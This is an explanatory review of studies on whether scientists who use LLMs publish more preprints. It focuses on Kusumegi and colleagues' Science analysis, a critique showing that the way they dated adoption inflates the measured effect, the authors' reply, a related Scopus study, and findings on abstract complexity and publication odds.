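*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) followed individual authors on three preprint servers and compared their output before and after the first sign of LLM use. The aim was to find out whether LLM users are the ones writing more papers, which submission totals can't show.

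### How the study dates adoption

The 2.1 million preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million are from arXiv, 221,000 from bioRxiv and 676,000 from the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The researchers excluded five arXiv categories, including machine learning and computer vision, to keep the boom in AI research from driving the results.

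The study scored each abstract with Liang and colleagues' mixture model and flagged it if the estimated LLM share was above 10%. An author's adoption date is the month of their first flagged preprint. From then on, the study treats the author as an LLM user, even if the model flags none of their later abstracts. Everyone listed on a flagged paper counts as an adopter, because an abstract doesn't show which co-author used the LLM.

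The study covers authors with at least four preprints from 2018 to 2021 and counts their preprints each month from January 2022 to June 2024. Authors with no flagged abstract by the end of that period form the comparison group, and each gets a random date between January 2023 and June 2024 in place of an adoption date.

The researchers then compared how much each group's output changed. Suppose adopters went from 0.20 to 0.30 preprints a month and the other authors from 0.20 to 0.22. The ratios would be 1.5 and 1.1, and the estimated increase would be 1.5 / 1.1 − 1, or 36%. The overall estimate leaves out the month of adoption, because an author must post a paper in that month to be flagged.

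| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% or 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

The article reports a 43.0% increase on arXiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, but its supplement reports 37.7% for that group and 43.0% for authors with East Asian names at any institution. The supplement is probably right, since it lists the two groups separately. If so, working in Asia was associated with a larger increase on bioRxiv and SSRN but not on arXiv.

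Kusumegi and colleagues think the increase is larger for these authors because LLMs reduce the cost of writing in a second language.

### Why busy months attract flags

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argue that the rule for dating adoption would make output appear to increase even if LLMs had no effect on it. Université Paris-Saclay reports that their criticism has appeared in PNAS. Contaldi cites the criticism as a reason for using calendar dates instead of detected adoption dates.

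Suppose nobody uses an LLM and the model wrongly flags 5% of abstracts at random. A month in which an author posts one preprint then has a 5% chance of containing a flag, and a month with three has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³). An author's first flag therefore tends to fall in a month when they post more preprints than usual.

Leaving out the month of an author's first flagged abstract doesn't solve the problem, because the months before it, by definition, contain no flagged abstracts. Busy months are more likely to contain a flag, so months without one are quieter than average. If an author posts an average of m preprints a month at random times, and the model flags a share p of them, the months without a flag average m × (1 − p) preprints.

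The study places no condition on an author's months after the first flag, so their average output returns to m. Authors in the comparison group never have a flagged abstract, so all their months after ChatGPT's release are selected for low output. The table shows the result when everyone averages 0.20 preprints a month and the model flags 15% of abstracts.

| Preprints per month | Before the date | After the date |
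|---|---|---|
| Authors with a flagged abstract | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Authors without one | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The study's method would report an increase of 18% (0.20 / 0.17 − 1), although nobody's habits changed. In general, the false increase is:

1 / (1 − p) − 1 = p / (1 − p)

The bias is 5% if the model flags 5% of abstracts, 18% if it flags 15%, and 37% if it flags 27%. It is the same for occasional and prolific authors because the formula doesn't include an author's usual output.

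A perfect detector would not remove the false increase. If authors used an LLM on a random 15% of their papers and the detector caught every case, the first detected use would still tend to fall in a month with more papers than usual. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the evidence, adds that authors whose output is already rising are more likely to count as adopters.

Renault and colleagues tested their argument on reconstructed arXiv data. They found similar increases when they assigned flags at random, when they flagged papers containing neutral keywords, and when they applied the method to years before ChatGPT. The flags could not reflect an effect of ChatGPT use in any of these tests. The pattern also appeared for simulated authors whose output never changed.

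#### The original robustness checks

Kusumegi and colleagues had already found the same increase with two other detectors, with an LLM sample from Meta's Llama 2, and when they counted only first and last authors as adopters. They also found it in each of the 86 arXiv fields with at least 200 authors. These checks help answer other objections, such as the choice of detector, but they all date adoption by an author's first flagged paper, so the false increase would appear in them too.

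The results for different thresholds are more informative.

| Threshold | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.1% | 59.8% | 61.2% |
| 10% (main result) | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 29.7% | 33.0% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 20.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |

The estimated effect shrinks as the threshold gets stricter, although one might expect it to grow if LLMs raise output, since a stricter threshold should pick out clearer cases. Kusumegi and colleagues say that a strict threshold leaves many real users in the comparison group, which narrows the difference between the groups. The estimates would also fall if the criticism were right, because a stricter threshold flags fewer abstracts and so produces a smaller false increase.

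To avoid misclassifying real users, the researchers also tried using two thresholds. They required a score above 50% to call someone an adopter, but removed anyone who had earlier posted an abstract scoring between 10% and 50%. The arXiv estimate was then 37.5%. This doesn't settle the question either, because both groups now have no abstract above 10% before adoption. The false increase therefore depends on the lower threshold and should be about as large as in the main result.

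The larger estimates for authors with Asian names have the same two explanations. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-generated sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, but by only 4.6 points when the first author worked in an English-speaking country. The model flags more abstracts from groups that use more LLM text. If it flagged 20% of one group's abstracts and 8% of another's, the false increases would be 25% and 9%.

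### The authors' reply

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the false increase exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They report that the model flagged 14.7% of papers at the main threshold. They also flagged papers at random at the same rate, ran the same analysis, and compared the results.

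The increase was larger after a real flag than after a random one by 0.119 on a logarithmic scale, or about 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 18%. With the 50% threshold, which flagged 5.4% of papers, the difference was about 20%.

So the real flags do carry information, but at a flag rate of 14.7%, the formula gives a false increase of 17%, nearly half of the 36.2% reported for arXiv. Removing this false increase by dividing 1.362 by 1.172 leaves an increase of about 16%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the flag rate applies to the original arXiv sample and that papers arrive at random.

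The researchers consider their 13% conservative. Their random "placebo" flags often fell on the same people as the real ones, so the placebo comparison would also include part of any real effect of LLMs. Authors with a real flag were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among those with a placebo flag as chance would predict. Both kinds of flag favour people who were busy in 2023 and 2024 for any reason, so this overlap is not evidence that LLMs raise output.

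#### Four other comparisons

The reply includes four designs that the quiet-month problem should not affect. The simplest takes authors with a flagged abstract in 2023 and compares their output in the first half of 2022 with their output in the first half of 2024. Neither period was used to determine who counted as an adopter. Their output rose by 17.3% between the two periods.

This design has no comparison group, so its estimate for adopters includes any general growth in publishing. The number of arXiv papers outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year, or 17% over two years. This isn't directly comparable with the adopters' growth, because some of arXiv's growth comes from new authors. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT gave −0.9%, which suggests that a fixed group of authors doesn't normally increase its output that fast. But the pandemic disrupted submissions in those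 years, so they may not be typical.

The second design is the most convincing. It compares authors whose first flagged abstract appeared in a given month with authors who posted the same number of preprints that month but had no flagged abstract yet. The second group can include authors whose abstracts are flagged later. Both groups are selected for posting few preprints in earlier months but not in later ones, so the false increase should cancel out.

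Adopters' output rose by about 7% more than the comparison group's (confidence interval 5% to 9%). Kusumegi and colleagues call this a lower bound because some people in the comparison group later adopt LLMs and may publish more as a result. That is reasonable if both groups' output would have followed the same trend without LLMs. But if ambitious authors adopt LLMs early and would have increased their output anyway, 7% could overstate the effect of LLMs.

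The other two designs give weaker support:

- **Earlier LLM use:** Authors posted more in quarters that followed heavier LLM use. In data from before ChatGPT, the corresponding estimates were negative and about as large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A test this noisy can't rule out a modest bias.
- **High and low scores:** The researchers flagged the same number of papers by two rules, choosing either those with the highest LLM scores or those with the lowest. When they flagged 0.2% of papers, the estimates differed by 15.3%. The false increase should be equal under both rules, so the scores must be related to output in some way.

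The evidence therefore supports a positive association, probably between 7% and 17% on arXiv rather than 36%. Because people decide for themselves whether and when to use an LLM, the researchers make no causal claim in either the original article or the reply.

### Social and behavioural scientists

Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, found an increase of similar size using a different method. They used the Scopus database to study journal articles from 2021 to 2024 in economics, psychology and the other social sciences.

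The researchers started with 65 marker words from earlier research and kept those that at least tripled in frequency between 2022 and 2024. They then calculated the share of words in each author's titles and abstracts that came from this list. They counted an author as an AI user if the average share was higher in 2023–2024 than in 2021–2022.

The study compared 8,120 AI users with a pool of 75,547 non-users. It matched each user to three non-users with a similar number of papers in 2021 and 2022, field, career length, gender, journal quality and proximity to English. Users published 15% more than their matches in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. The average impact factor of their journals also rose, by 1.3% and 2.0%. Output rose more for early-career researchers and for people outside English-speaking countries.

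The study has no adoption month, so the quiet-month problem doesn't arise in the same form, but how many papers an author writes still affects whether they count as a user. Most authors rarely used these words before ChatGPT, so one appearance in a later abstract can be enough to raise their share. An author with six later papers has more chances for that to happen than an author with two.

Suppose that 1,000 authors have identical records up to 2022, and that none of their papers from those years contains a marker word. In 2023–2024, half of them publish two papers and half publish six, for reasons unrelated to AI. Each of these papers has a 10% chance of containing a marker word.

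| Papers in 2023–2024 | Authors | Chance of at least one marker word | Classified as users | Classified as non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 19% | 95 | 405 |
| 6 | 500 | 47% | 234 | 266 |

Users average 4.8 papers and non-users 3.6, a difference of 35%. Matching doesn't remove this difference, because the authors were already identical before 2023. The size of the difference depends on how much authors' output varies, so the example shows only that selection could produce an effect as large as the published one.

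To check their results, Filimonovic and colleagues dropped the 5%, 10% or 15% of users with the smallest increase in marker words. The results hardly changed, but even the strictest version kept 85% of the users. They also found no difference between the groups' trends before ChatGPT, but they had matched the groups on output in both of the earlier years, so a difference was unlikely to appear.

The 15% increase in 2023 is another reason for caution, because many articles published that year were already finished when ChatGPT came out, so LLMs had little time to affect output. Selection would produce a difference immediately, since papers from 2023 help determine who counts as a user.

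Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved differences between users and non-users could affect their estimates. Randomly assigning access to LLMs, as the ICML experiment did for reviewers, would remove these differences. A simpler improvement would be to classify authors by their 2023 papers and measure their output only in 2024.

### Checking the effect against submission totals

If a share f of authors adopts LLMs and each adopter writes a fraction g more, total output should rise by about f × g, assuming that adopters and other authors had similar output before. For example, if half of all authors adopt LLMs and each writes 36% more, the total rises by 18%.

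Contaldi found that arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, or about 35% in total. If LLMs caused 18% growth, growth from other causes was much slower than usual. The table shows how fast submissions would have grown without LLMs for three possible sizes of the LLM effect, assuming half of authors had adopted LLMs by the end of the period.

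| Increase per adopter | Increase in total output | Growth per year without LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 13% | 6% | 6.4% |
| 7% | 3.5% | 7.1% |

arXiv as a whole has historically grown by 9% or 10% a year. The 36% effect would require underlying growth outside computer science to have dropped to less than half of that rate just as LLMs arrived. An effect of 7% or 13% would hardly be visible in the totals.

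However, Contaldi's counts by field start in January 2022, so they don't show how fast papers outside computer science grew before ChatGPT. Computer science was already growing faster than most other fields, so the rate for the others was probably below arXiv's overall 9%. If it was about 4%, growth of 8.1% would be an acceleration, which could be consistent with a large effect of LLMs. Extending the counts back to 2015 would show whether growth accelerated.

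Several other explanations could reconcile a large increase per author with a small increase in the total.

The gap between adopters and non-adopters can widen without total output rising if non-adopters publish less. If equal numbers of adopters and non-adopters start with the same output, and adopters then write 15% more while non-adopters write 15% less, the total stays the same, but the estimated effect is 1.15 / 0.85 − 1, or 35%. This could happen if adopters attracted students and collaborators who would otherwise have worked with non-adopters.

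Larger teams can also raise each author's paper count without increasing the total number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues tested for this by dividing credit for each paper equally among its authors. The estimates were similar, so larger teams are unlikely to explain much of the increase.

The study also covers only established authors. If they write half of all preprints and their combined output rises by 18%, the total rises by only 9%. This would reduce the conflict with Contaldi's figures but not remove it.

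Misdated adoption is the simplest explanation, because a false increase adds no papers to the total. The placebo tests also support it directly. Once the estimate falls to between 7% and 17%, little discrepancy remains.

These results describe LLMs from 2023 and early 2024, which people used mainly for writing, so they can't show how much more an author publishes with the agents that became available in late 2025. Contaldi suggests that the time an agent saves on a paper could account for increases as large as those in the *Science* study, but bases this on producing a single paper.

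### Complex writing and the chance of publication

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether an abstract's style still gives a clue to a paper's quality. They measured writing complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula for readability:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about −21. Increasing the average to 2.1 syllables per word raises the score to about −4, so word length has a large effect. The score measures how difficult a text is to read, not how well it is written.

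As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a journal or at a conference by mid-2024. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among unflagged papers but a lower chance among flagged ones. A separate analysis of reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

The table shows, from the published coefficients, how the odds of publication change when complexity rises by 20 points, controlling for the month of posting and the field.

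| Server | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged, with controls | Flagged, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

The reversal remains after adding the controls but becomes small on arXiv and bioRxiv. For a preprint with a 50% chance of publication, a 4% fall in the odds lowers the chance to 49%. Complexity did not strongly predict publication on these two servers, even for papers without a flag.

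The month matters because a preprint from May 2024 had almost no time to reach a journal before the data ended. LLM use was growing, so flagged papers were newer on average. If newer LLM-assisted abstracts were also more complex, complexity would appear to reduce the chance of publication when the real cause was that newer papers had less time to be published.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM text often disguises weak research. Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose an LLM polished half of the flagged abstracts, which have a complexity of −20 and a 50% chance of publication, and wrote the other half, which have a complexity of 0 and a 40% chance. Complexity makes no difference within either group, but across all flagged papers, those with more complex abstracts are less likely to be published.

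In this example, complexity shows how much the author relied on the LLM. People who let an LLM write the whole abstract may have less experience or may have spent less time on the research. Several of the study's other results fit this explanation. The reversal came mostly from long words rather than long sentences, and many of the words that LLMs use unusually often are long. The reversal also appeared for promotional words and for clauses with "-ing" verbs, both of which were more common in the flagged abstracts.

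LLMs may also change which papers get written. An author who would once have abandoned a weak study because it was hard to write up can now finish it, and the preprint has complex prose but a low chance of publication. This would make style a weaker signal of quality even if LLMs had no effect on the papers that authors would have written anyway.

Reviewers may also recognise LLM prose and dislike it, in which case a complex abstract could reduce a paper's chance of publication whatever the quality of the research. To separate this effect from that of weak research, an experimenter could have an LLM rewrite randomly chosen abstracts and ask reviewers to score papers that are otherwise identical.
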